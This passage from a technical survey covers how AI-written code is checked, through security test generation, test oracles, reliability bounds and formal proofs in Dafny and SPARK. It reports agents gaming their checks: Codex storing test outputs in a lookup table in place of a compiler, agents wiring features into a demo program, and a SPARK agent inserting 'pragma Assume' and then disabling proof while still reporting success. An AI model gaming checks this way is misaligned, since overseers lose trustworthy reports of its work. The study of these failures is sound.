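Three reviewers then rated a sample of tasks on nine points, such as whether the tests were correct and covered the important behaviour. All three gave the same answer on 95% of the individual points. But they agreed on whether a task met all nine for only 64% of the tasks, since disagreeing on one point was enough to change that verdict. Running and judging one model's solutions to all the tasks in one language cost about $6 and took 50 minutes, with 50 tasks running at a time.

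AutoBaxBuilder automates nearly all of this work for web backends. von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, describe a process in four steps:

1. GPT-5 invents an application and describes its interface. Four models, including GPT-5, each write a version of it.
2. GPT-5 writes functional tests and runs them on the four versions. When a test fails, it decides whether the test or the code is wrong and repairs it. In the first round of code repairs, it sees only the log and not the test, so that it can't fit the code to a faulty test.
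3. It looks for possible vulnerabilities and writes an exploit for each.
4. It runs the exploit on one version, then makes a second version by repairing the vulnerability or inserting it. It makes this change without seeing the exploit. The process keeps the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the repaired one.

The last step is the same check as for Ben's test. The altered version must also still pass the functional tests.

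One exploit attacks a service that searches files for a given text. It hides a command in the search text, and the command writes a random marker to a new file. The attack counts as successful only if the new file contains that marker. The experts who wrote the original BaxBench exploits had tested this service only for path traversal and missed the command injection.

The researchers measured the quality of the tests by generating new ones for the 28 existing BaxBench scenarios and comparing them with the experts' tests:

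| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Solutions on which both sets of functional tests gave the same verdict | 80.9% |
| Unsound exploits found in an audit by one of the researchers | 1 of 71 |
| Insecure solutions that only the experts' exploits detected | 164, among 2,227 working solutions |

Some of the disagreements were the experts' mistakes, including two faulty functional tests. Compared with the experts' tests, the generated exploits also flagged more than twice as many solutions as insecure, partly because they tried more kinds of attack. Most of the 164 insecure solutions that the generated exploits missed stored passwords in plain text. The experts' test checked the database for this, but GPT-5 never suggested doing so.

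Four reviewers, three of them co-authors, also examined tests for 12 scenarios, six of which were new. They judged the exploit sound in 97% of their ratings. They rated its coverage as high in 71% of cases but seldom agreed about coverage, so it is unclear how many variants of each attack the exploits would detect.

A new scenario cost $3.90 on average and took about two hours of computing. Human work fell from three hours of writing to 15 minutes of checking. The researchers left out exploits that try to exhaust a server's memory, because it was often unclear how much memory use was too much.

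### How often do test oracles make mistakes?

In the booking test, a program can determine the result by comparing two database records. Patir and colleagues give an example with less to compare, in which two programs both return nothing when an attacker requests a forbidden file. One rejects the path at once, but the other tries to access the file and fails. Only a record of each program's steps reveals the difference.

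The tester can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a better input. AutoBaxBuilder's tests for path traversal place a file with random text outside the permitted folder. If the program returns that text, the attack has succeeded. If the program opens the file but returns nothing, a person or a language model has to judge what happened.

DualGauge uses GPT-5 nano, a small model, to judge security tests. The model receives the code, the attack, the record of the run and the outcome the test requires. In a comparison with human verdicts on 307 test results, about half of them from security tests, the system made 36 mistakes. It passed 16 results that should have failed and failed 20 that should have passed. Two larger models made about as many mistakes.

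*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the research, warns that plausible-looking code can mislead a model acting as a judge, and that a model may be a poor judge of code from its own family. DualGauge's judge, a GPT model, did not favour its own family, wrongly accepting about 10% of insecure results from GPT models and about 20% of those from other models.

A pattern search examines the code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two widely used tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. Semgrep looks for code that matches written rules, and CodeQL can also follow data from one function to another. Both are practical to run on every change, but they can miss real vulnerabilities and flag safe code.

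Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared both tools with human verdicts on 1,080 AI-written code samples, of which 61% were secure. Semgrep's reports were correct for 65% of the samples and CodeQL's for 61%. Calling every sample secure would also have been right 61% of the time. If "correct" here means the right choice between secure and insecure, the published shares imply the error rates for the two tools in this table:

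| Oracle | Insecure code that passes | Secure code that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the outcome (AutoBaxBuilder) | 164 solutions missed, among 2,227 working ones | 1 unsound exploit in 71 |
| Language model as judge (DualGauge) | 16 of 133 results (12%) | 20 of 174 results (11%) |
| Pattern search with Semgrep | About 44% | About 30% |
| Pattern search with CodeQL | About 74% | About 16% |

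The rows cover different code and different kinds of flaw, so they cannot be used to rank the methods precisely. The result in the first row also depends on how good the exploits were, because the oracle can only check attacks that somebody tried.

Pattern searches do better when the rules fit the task. In a manual check of 40 outputs reported in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL gave one false alarm and missed two vulnerabilities. Of the study's 41 rules, 12 were specific to the benchmark's scenarios. A model trained for the job can also do better than general rules. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a small model trained as a judge was more accurate than CodeQL and another analysis tool, including on 142 AI-written samples labelled by people.

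A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is secure. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) examined 654 Python files in which neither Semgrep nor Bandit, a similar tool for Python, had found a problem. One AI agent looked for vulnerabilities the tools had missed, and another tried to exploit them. The attacks succeeded at least partly against 95 files (14.5%). The files came from collections of risky or deliberately vulnerable code, so the share in ordinary projects is probably lower. The agents may also have misjudged some attacks or missed some vulnerabilities.

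A general pattern search would also miss the deleted permission check in the booking service. The remaining code looks up a booking, changes its state and saves it, as many harmless functions do.

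## What can still be wrong when every test passes?

When every test passes, either the code is sound or the tests missed a flaw. How strongly passing them all suggests that the code is sound depends on how the testers chose the inputs.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose that a program fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in ordinary use. Testers draw n inputs at random from that use and run the program on each. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

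*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

*p ≈ 3/n.*

After 300 passes with no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 runs of 300 tests would finish without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is at most 0.1% takes 3,000 passes.

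The calculation works only if each input is as likely in the tests as in real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this as matching the "operational profile". Handwritten acceptance tests don't meet this condition, because people choose the cases. Fuzzing may not meet it either, since a fuzzer might never generate typical inputs, as *STADS* (2018) notes. So a team whose booking service passes 221 hand-picked tests can't conclude that fewer than 1.4% of its users' requests will fail.

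Even when the bound is valid, it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose that a C program reads the length of a message as a 32-bit number, adds one, and reserves that many bytes of memory. For the largest possible length, 4,294,967,295, the sum wraps round to zero. The program then reserves no space and writes the message over other data. Only one length in 2³² triggers the flaw. If testers try a million random lengths, the probability that they find it is

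*1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000/4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.02%.*

If a million tests with random lengths all pass, the failure rate for random lengths is below three in a million. But an attacker who has read the code sends the largest length on the first try, and the attack works every time.

Testing the smallest and largest values also finds this flaw. If the function is fast, a computer can try all 2³² lengths in minutes. A function that takes two such numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second, so covering them all usually requires a proof.

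One forbidden result is enough to violate a security requirement that covers every input. When a contract instead allows a certain failure rate, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that one failure doesn't show whether the program exceeds it.

### Five gaps that tests leave

Tests check only what somebody thought to require. None of the 42 DNS resolvers in Li and colleagues' study used random capitals, a defence that the specification didn't mention. A requirement can also be well known and still have no test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler had passed a respected suite of more than 900 C programs, but the suite never checked whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler accepted a program that passes three values to a function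 that takes two, and another that defines the same variable twice. It passed more than 97% of tests on valid programs that combine several features. A booking service tested only with permitted requests could similarly accept requests it should refuse.

Parts that work separately can fail together. In the same study, one AI-written database had separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. It passed every test of a single feature but only 35% of the tests that combined features. For example, when a query joined employees to departments and grouped the result by a column from the joined table, the grouping code couldn't find that column. Combinations can also create security flaws. In Home Assistant, the web server delivered a log file without the login check that protected other pages.

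Timing can make the same test pass on one run and fail on the next. According to *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book about programs that do several things at once, it takes 458 clean runs to rule out, with 99% confidence, a fault that appears in 1% of runs. If testers can make the fault appear in 30% of runs, perhaps by sending all the requests at the same moment, 13 clean runs are enough. Tests with small, ordinary inputs also don't reveal excessive use of memory or computing time. The solution that the Agent Security League had wrongly counted as secure had this flaw. According to Compagna, the security test it failed checks for memory exhaustion.

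Deployment settings can undo a protection that works in every test. Suppose a gateway handles logins for the booking service and adds the user's name to each request it passes on. In the tests, all requests go through the gateway. On the live system, a wrong firewall setting also lets outsiders reach the service directly, so an attacker can send a request with any name attached. Because the code is the same in both places, only a test of the live system from outside can reveal the mistake.

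Software can also become insecure after it passes its tests. For example, a program might unpack uploaded archives with a library that rejects file names containing "..". A later version of the library makes this check optional and turns it off by default. If the build system installs that version after the tests have run, an attacker can write files outside the permitted folder, even though the program's own code has not changed. Freezing the library's version prevents this but also blocks security fixes, so the team has to update the library deliberately and rerun the tests each time.

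Changes to the program itself carry the same risk. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 consecutive requests on 140 Python projects. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, work on a later request broke a test that had passed earlier. The agents usually broke something they had built themselves. The tests were held out, so the agents had no warning. The environments had frozen dependencies, so the results don't include damage from library updates.

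### When the agent can see the tests

A pass is weaker evidence if the agent could see the tests while writing its code. SpecBench measures this effect by comparing results on visible and held-out tests across 30 tasks, which range from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. It can run these tests and revise its code repeatedly. The held-out tests combine the same features but add no requirements, and a reference solution passes both sets.

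The researchers ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but Claude Code scored 43–48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones. Models with better general test scores had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. The worst gap increased with program size, from 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks above 25,000.

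These four programs show how differently a high visible score can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's final C "compiler" | 97% | 0% |
| An earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| The database with separate parts | 100% | 35% |
| The C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones didn't compile anything. Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The program only looked up the stored result for each input. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that worked better, but the software managing the run discarded it because it selected the version with the highest score on the visible tests.

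Deliberate shortcuts like this were rare, and parts that failed when combined were much more common. Combined features are harder to build, so an honest attempt can also do worse on the held-out tests, as the earlier compiler did by 10 points. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues therefore use too broad a label when they call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means that an agent raises its score without achieving the goal.

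Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set reduced the gap for the database from 35 to 9 points but increased it for the C compiler by 25 points. SpecBench also tests whether programs work, not whether they resist attacks. The closest security parallel in the earlier experiments is Kimi 2.6's gateways, which passed every visible functional test after repairs but did not follow the rule on overlapping pieces.

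An agent can adapt to tests even when it can't read them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a table for web pages as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse. The 222 tests operated the table in a browser through a small demonstration program. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the tests but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

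Eleven of these 12 runs ended with 221 or 222 tests passing. The agent in the other run never used the tests, and its library passed 161. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had written at least one feature directly into the demonstration program, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent reported the work as complete without delivering a library.

The researchers confirmed the problem by disabling the resizing code in two of the libraries. In one, all 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demonstration program had its own copy of that code. In the other, 12 of the 29 failed. This is the same check as deleting the permission rule from the booking service.

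Tests that an agent writes itself are even weaker evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of features that change over time, agents often finished a stage with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the held-out tests for the new behaviour. In a comparison within the same tasks and stages, the share was 52.9% when the agent's last test run had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own result did little to predict the held-out result.

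In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen and Peng (2026) studied 5,000 recorded runs and found that the agents' test files contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one. This may be one reason code can be wrong when every test passes. A printed value helps an agent find a fault, but the test passes whatever the value is.

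### Held-out tests and the loss of feedback

Held-out tests exposed the lookup table in SpecBench, but they don't always help much. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that held-out tests only minimally improved the detection of shortcuts, while a language model judge detected clear cases well. That study used self-contained programming problems, and held-out tests probably matter more for large programs, where parts can pass their own tests but fail when combined.

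Their main cost is that the agent loses useful feedback. In the table experiment, agents without access to the tests built real libraries but passed only 148–189 of the 222 tests. Liang and colleagues measured both sides of this exchange for security, with 465 attempts under each condition:

| | Visible tests withheld | Visible tests shown in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all visible tests | 213 | 389 |
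| Of these, failed a held-out test | 12 (5.6%) | 73 (18.8%) |
| Passed both sets | 201 | 316 |

Showing the agent the tests produced more good code, but it also made a pass less reliable as evidence of quality. One function that checks web addresses passed every visible test but failed held-out tests using addresses with user information before the site's name. For example, https://club.example@attacker.example seems to lead to the club's site, but a browser goes to attacker.example. Rerunning the visible tests couldn't help the agent repair this flaw, because none of them failed.

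Limited feedback recovers part of the loss. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, then allowed one round of repairs. The share of chains that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59% on average. For two models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some point.

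A team could therefore show the agent some tests for each requirement and hold back others that use different kinds of attack. When a held-out test fails, the team can tell the agent which requirement the code violated without revealing the test's input. Because the agent can learn something about the held-out tests from each report, the team also needs to keep some tests unused until the final decision.

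### Protected, independent and fresh tests

Making the test files read-only causes little inconvenience unless a test is wrong or a requirement changes, in which case the agent has to wait for somebody with permission to edit the file. The build system can also restore the original files before the final run, which undoes any changes the agent made to them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that hiding tests nearly eliminated their exploitation but lowered performance on ordinary tasks, while read-only files preserved that performance but prevented only some forms of exploitation.

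Protecting a test doesn't help if its author misunderstood the requirement. When a model writes tests after seeing faulty code, it often copies the fault into the expected results. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) reports that such tests detect significantly fewer faults than tests generated independently of the code. The person or model writing the tests should therefore write them from the requirement before seeing the code.

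Independent tests take more work, even with a second model. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that giving a model a plain-language description of the intended behaviour improved its tests, but people still had to check the expected results. Independent authors can also make different assumptions. For example, one test used the password "pass1" when the code required eight characters. Someone then has to decide what the requirement means, which takes time but can reveal an ambiguity before users encounter it.

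A second agent can't reliably judge the finished code either. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models pairs of implementations of the same request, one correct and one wrong. The models told them apart in only 4–19% of the pairs. Some accepted most of the wrong code, while the stricter ones rejected about half of the correct code.

Writing new tests for each release helps when agents have already seen the old ones. Public benchmarks have the same problem. Compagna reports that some agents reproduced known fixes in security benchmarks and that Endor Labs corrected the scores. The SusVibes researchers have since released a strengthened set of tasks, which Endor Labs plans to use in its ranking. Replacing tasks makes old and new scores harder to compare, so an organisation that tracks progress has to run some systems on both sets.

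For a company's own software, most of the work is writing and checking new tests, and AutoBaxBuilder can reduce that work for web backends. Property-based tests take less work and solve part of the problem because they can generate new inputs for every release, but somebody still has to look for new misuse cases. The company also has to keep running the old tests, since they detect when a later change breaks an existing protection.

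## When can a proof replace tests?

In the earlier C program, only one message length in 2³² triggered the flaw, so a million random tests would almost certainly have missed it. A proof covers every length, because the verifier, the program that checks the proof, treats the length as an unknown number and establishes what the code does for every possible value.

### A contract for a copy routine

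Formal verification starts from a contract. The precondition P says what must be true when a routine starts, and the postcondition Q says what the routine guarantees when it finishes. The claim to prove about the code C is:

*{P} C {Q}: if P is true and C runs to its end, then Q is true.*

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny routine that copies the first n characters of one array into another could look like this:

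```dafny
method Copy(src: array<char>, dst: array<char>, n: nat)
  requires n <= src.Length && n <= dst.Length
  modifies dst
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> dst[k] == src[k]
  ensures forall k :: n <= k < dst.Length ==> dst[k] == old(dst[k])
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> dst[k] == src[k]
    invariant forall k :: i <= k < dst.Length ==> dst[k] == old(dst[k])
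  {
    dst[i] := src[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that both arrays hold at least n characters. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that the first n characters of `dst` match `src` and the rest of `dst` keeps its old contents. The `invariant` lines state facts that are true before and after every pass through the loop. The verifier needs them because the number of passes isn't known in advance.

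From the code and the contract, Dafny generates proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be true for the contract to hold. The obligation for writing to `dst[i]` is:

*if 0 ≤ i, i < n and n ≤ dst.Length, then 0 ≤ i < dst.Length.*

Dafny passes each obligation to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. The solver searches for values that break the obligation. A violation here would require an i with i < n ≤ dst.Length ≤ i, which is impossible because i cannot be smaller than itself. The write therefore stays inside the array for every n and every pair of arrays that the precondition allows. If the author deletes `n <= dst.Length`, the solver can find a counterexample, such as n = 10, dst.Length = 4 and i = 4, and Dafny rejects the routine.

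Dafny must also prove that the loop invariants are true at the start, when i = 0, and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariants become the postcondition. Dafny proves that the loop ends by showing that n − i shrinks with each pass.

The proof still depends on assumptions. Dafny checks the precondition wherever other verified code calls `Copy`, but a program in another language can call the compiled routine with a length that is too large. The verifier, the solver and the compiler must also work correctly. Two Dafny arrays are either the same array or separate, but two regions of memory in C can partly overlap, so a C version would need a further precondition to rule that out.

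### Security software written by agents and checked by a prover

A proof is equally valid whoever wrote the code, which makes proof attractive for agents that write code faster than people can review it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a trial at the German security company secunet in which coding agents wrote security software in SPARK, an Ada subset designed for proof, and also wrote the contracts and loop invariants. GNATprove, the SPARK verifier, either proved each obligation or returned an error for the agent to fix. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the specifications but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

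The agents, first Codex with GPT-5.5 and then Claude Code with Opus 4.8, wrote encryption and hash functions, several schemes designed to resist quantum computers, and software for secure connections (TLS, SSH and VPNs). They also built a messaging client that runs without a general-purpose operating system. The agents wrote all but 1,800 of the collection's 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations.

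"Proved" has two meanings here. GNATprove showed that the code for the SHA hash functions, AES encryption and the key-exchange function X25519 computes what a mathematical model defines. For the quantum-resistant schemes and the connection software, it mostly showed only that the code has no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array. There is therefore no proof that the TLS client keeps messages secret.

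Philipp added three weaker kinds of check:

| Layer | What it checks | Defects it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Run-time errors for all inputs, and full function for some modules | Errors that the agent repaired as it worked (Philipp gives no count) |
| Known-answer tests | Exact results for inputs published with a standard | An encoder that was right for only one size of key |
| Interoperability tests | Whether the software works with independent programs, such as OpenSSH | Two swapped fields in the SSH key calculation |
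| Timing checks | Whether running time reveals a secret | No specific defect reported |

The encoder belonged to FrodoKEM, one of the quantum-resistant schemes. It always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. That version passed its known-answer tests, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The SSH defect was harder to see. The standard derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped the second and third. GNATprove proved every obligation because no contract specified the order. The agent's code completed the opening exchange with OpenSSH because that exchange doesn't use those keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. If the agent had written both sides, both would probably have contained the same swap, and the connection would have worked.

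The agent also bypassed the prover. When it couldn't prove some obligations for ML-KEM, another quantum-resistant scheme, it inserted `pragma Assume`, a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned this use of the command in the agent's instructions, the agent switched off proof for whole sections of code instead. An automatic ban on that wouldn't work because some code, such as networking code, has to stay outside the proof, so people still had to review the exclusions.

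ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation, while supervising the agent's version took about six hours. Based on this one comparison, the agent reduced working time 40-fold, or about 20-fold if review and preparing the agent's instructions are included.

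### Searching all behaviour up to a limit

Loop invariants are hard to write, and most existing code has no contracts. Bounded model checking avoids the need for invariants by checking only a limited number of passes through each loop. With a limit of eight, the checker writes out the loop body in a C version of `Copy` eight times and uses a solver to check whether any input causes a bad write. This can miss a fault that first appears on the ninth pass, so the result covers all inputs only if the tool also shows that the loop never runs more than eight times.

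Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, combine this method with AI agents. Their system, BMC-Agent, has a model propose a contract for each function, and a bounded model checker then tests the function against it. One example comes from VibeOS, an operating system of 15,000 lines written largely by AI. A function called `read_u32` reads four bytes starting at an address p:

1. The model proposes the precondition that p is not empty.
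2. The checker finds a counterexample, in which p points to fewer than four bytes and the function reads past the end.
3. The system looks for a caller that could supply such an address and finds none.
4. The model tightens the precondition: p must point to at least four readable bytes.
5. The checker confirms that `read_u32` is safe under the new contract, and the system uses this contract when it checks the functions that call it.

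The fourth step is risky because a strict enough precondition makes any counterexample disappear, including one that reveals a real flaw. BMC-Agent therefore uses a solver to check that known callers always satisfy the new precondition. Callers outside the project could still pass a short buffer.

On 600 functions of VibeOS, BMC-Agent reported 43 possible defects, and the researchers confirmed 21 by reading the code. FM-Agent, which uses a language model instead of a solver to reason about the contracts, reported 120, of which 20 were confirmed. BMC-Agent found mostly arithmetic and memory errors. FM-Agent also found six functions that broke their stated contract or did things in the wrong order, such as a sound driver that reported success after a failure. None of BMC-Agent's confirmed defects were of that kind. The search took an average of 85 seconds per function and cost an estimated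 $0.15.

BMC-Agent also found seven defects in a C compiler written mostly by AI. Linux maintainers had merged 14 of the researchers' 42 proposed fixes by 23 November 2026, most of them for faulty clean-up after an error in a hardware driver. BMC-Agent's label "verified clean" means that the checker found no violation of the selected properties in a function within the limit, under a contract that a model inferred. This is stronger evidence than a clean scan but weaker than the proof of `Copy`.

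### How well can models write proofs?

Until recently, the shortage of people who could write proofs kept formal verification out of most projects. Models have changed this quickly:

| Benchmark | Best result in the original study | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA: 189 short programs in Lean | 4.9% (2025) | 100% |
| NTP4VC: 600 proof obligations, many from industrial software | 3.0% | 99.5% |
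| DafnyBench: 782 Dafny programs with their proof hints removed | 68.0% (2024) | 92.7% |

Both Lean results come from EasyProver, which Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues built on Claude Fable 5 and describe in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). Lean is a programming language and proof checker in which the author has to supply much more of the proof than in Dafny. EasyProver's scores include a few statements it disproved, and the earlier systems had different budgets, so the rows show the trend better than the exact gain. Other systems had come close in the meantime. Harmonic's Aristotle resolved 96.8% of VERINA in 2025, and DafnyPro reached 86.2% on DafnyBench. In February, *AlgoVeri* (2026) found Dafny the most practical language for models and Lean a significant barrier, but by October EasyProver had resolved all 77 of that benchmark's Lean tasks.

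Realistic code is still harder. Ganguly and colleagues took Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated them automatically into Lean, and had a model write statements about them. Proofs of these statements have to deal with details such as numeric overflow. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each.

Proofs are also hard to complete for whole projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in total. Codex with GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications within the 90-minute limit but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on the same few facts about the whole program, which it never found. Claims that a result accounts for every relevant input had the highest failure rate, 47.1%. Newer models such as Fable 5, which was not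 tested, may do better.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The strongest objection to relying on proofs is that a verifier compares code with a specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. Better proof-writing cannot supply a missing requirement. If one agent writes both the code and the specification, it can misread the standard and then prove that the code satisfies the mistaken specification. It can also weaken the specification when that is easier than repairing the code.

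If the agent left out the first `ensures` line of `Copy`, a routine that does nothing would satisfy the contract, because it never writes past the buffer and leaves the rest of `dst` unchanged.

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reports many contracts of this kind in public benchmarks. One routine calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its only postcondition was that the answer is not negative, so Dafny also accepted a version that always returns 0. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the right answer is 462.

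They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool alters the code until it finds a version that Dafny still accepts but that gives a different result. In one benchmark, a model had written specifications that were meant to be strong, but 70.2% of those in files with a single routine were weak.

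A weak specification in this sense can still be a good security requirement. "Return nothing from outside /srv/reports" and "never write past the buffer" both allow many results. A proof of either is worth having, even if tests still have to check the program's main function. Problems start when someone takes "verified" to mean that the program is correct.

A verifier can accept a program without proving that it produces the right result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of simple tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs contained any postcondition. The method's sample prompt expressed the expected results as run-time checks, which Dafny assumes to be true during the proof. The researchers' own system required a separate specification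 for every program, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another.

Three other studies measured the specifications directly:

- Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, asked agents to turn 581 programming problems into specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and other leading models for 51–58%.
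- Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted together with their AI-written contracts. Only 42.3% of the contracts passed all three of their checks. About 24% had a definite fault, meaning a concrete counterexample or a condition that was trivially true or false. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old by now.
- Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report a best score of only 28%. But their method needs a model to prove that each specification accepts the right results, and the best model could do this for only 30% of the specifications that experts had written. The low score therefore says more about proof-writing with late-2025 models than about their specifications.

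Human-written specifications contain errors too. Wang and colleagues selected 61 suspicious contracts from the 762 reference contracts in their study and found likely defects in 36 of them.

The objection applies to tests too, because they also depend on somebody's idea of the right result. And a contract can be much easier to review than the code. If an agent replaces the loop in `Copy` with something faster, the contract stays the same, and a reviewer who has approved it doesn't need to read the new code to know that it stays inside the buffer. This advantage shrinks when the specification is as long as the program.

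### Checking the specification

Several of these studies include methods that a team could use on its own contracts. For `Copy`, they would work as follows:

| Check | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Look for trivial conditions | `requires n < 0` excludes every call, since n can't be negative | A contract that any code satisfies |
| Try to verify wrong code | A version with an empty body must fail | A missing guarantee |
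| Apply the contract to sample results | When n = 2, copying "abc" over "----" may give "ab--" but not "ax--" or "abc-" | A condition that is too loose or too strict |
| Compare with an independent contract | Prove that each contract implies the other | Any difference, unless both authors made the same mistake |
| Ask the owner, or read the standard | Should the routine refuse a text that is too long, or cut it short? | A precise statement of the wrong rule |

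Trying wrong code works like mutation testing, with a proof in place of the test run. Silva and colleagues' tool automatically found a wrong version of the code for 91.9% of the weak specifications in their collection.

Checking against sample results takes less work but is less thorough. In Wang and colleagues' study, samples exposed faults in 23.6% of the accepted programs. Of the contracts that passed every sample, the researchers could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. Asking a model to judge the specification isn't a safe alternative, because in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison the judge missed 26% of the failures that the samples revealed.

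A specification can also be impossible to meet. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no code could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradicted each other. These proofs exposed errors that people had missed when reviewing the benchmark.

The agent must also be unable to change the specification or bypass the proof. The system that achieved the DafnyBench score above, described in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), rejects any file that drops one of the original `requires` or `ensures` lines. It also rejects commands that make Dafny accept something without proof. After Dafny has checked the file, a second model looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the contract so that it is always true. Ganguly and colleagues separate the roles further by having one agent write the statement and another, which can't edit it, prove it.

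### Which security properties can be proved today?

Proof works best when the property has an exact definition and depends only on the code:

| Property | Is proof practical? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No access outside an array, overflow or similar error | Yes, in languages with a good verifier | The tool can generate the obligations itself |
| A cipher or hash function follows its standard | Yes, for simpler algorithms | The standard defines the exact result |
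| A parser follows the rules of a data format | Often | The format has a written grammar |
| A protocol keeps messages secret | With specialised tools | The claim concerns several machines and an attacker |
| Access rules hold across a whole application | Seldom | The proof needs models of the web framework and the database |
| Running time reveals no secret | Seldom | Ordinary contracts describe results, not time |
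| The program stays within time and memory limits | Seldom | Ordinary contracts don't mention them |
| The live system has safe settings | No | The settings are outside the code |

For the first row, a model doesn't need to write the specification. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) compared two rule-based tools with three models that each had one attempt at annotating C programs. The rule-based annotations led to successful proofs more reliably, although they covered only safety properties such as staying within array bounds.

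Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified solutions to programming-contest problems against the contests' original tests to see whether proved code also stays within time and memory limits. Only 38 passed. The other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit, but none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from translating Dafny into Python, but some agents also chose methods that were easy to prove and slow to run. Proved code still needs tests for time and memory use and for timing leaks, which Philipp checked with separate tools.

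For the court-booking service, a proof of the access rules might add little. If one function makes every access decision, based only on the user's role, the owner, the operation and the state of the booking, the 81 tests already cover all its possible inputs. Proving that every page, search and export calls that function is harder, because it depends on code that the team didn't write and that has no contracts.

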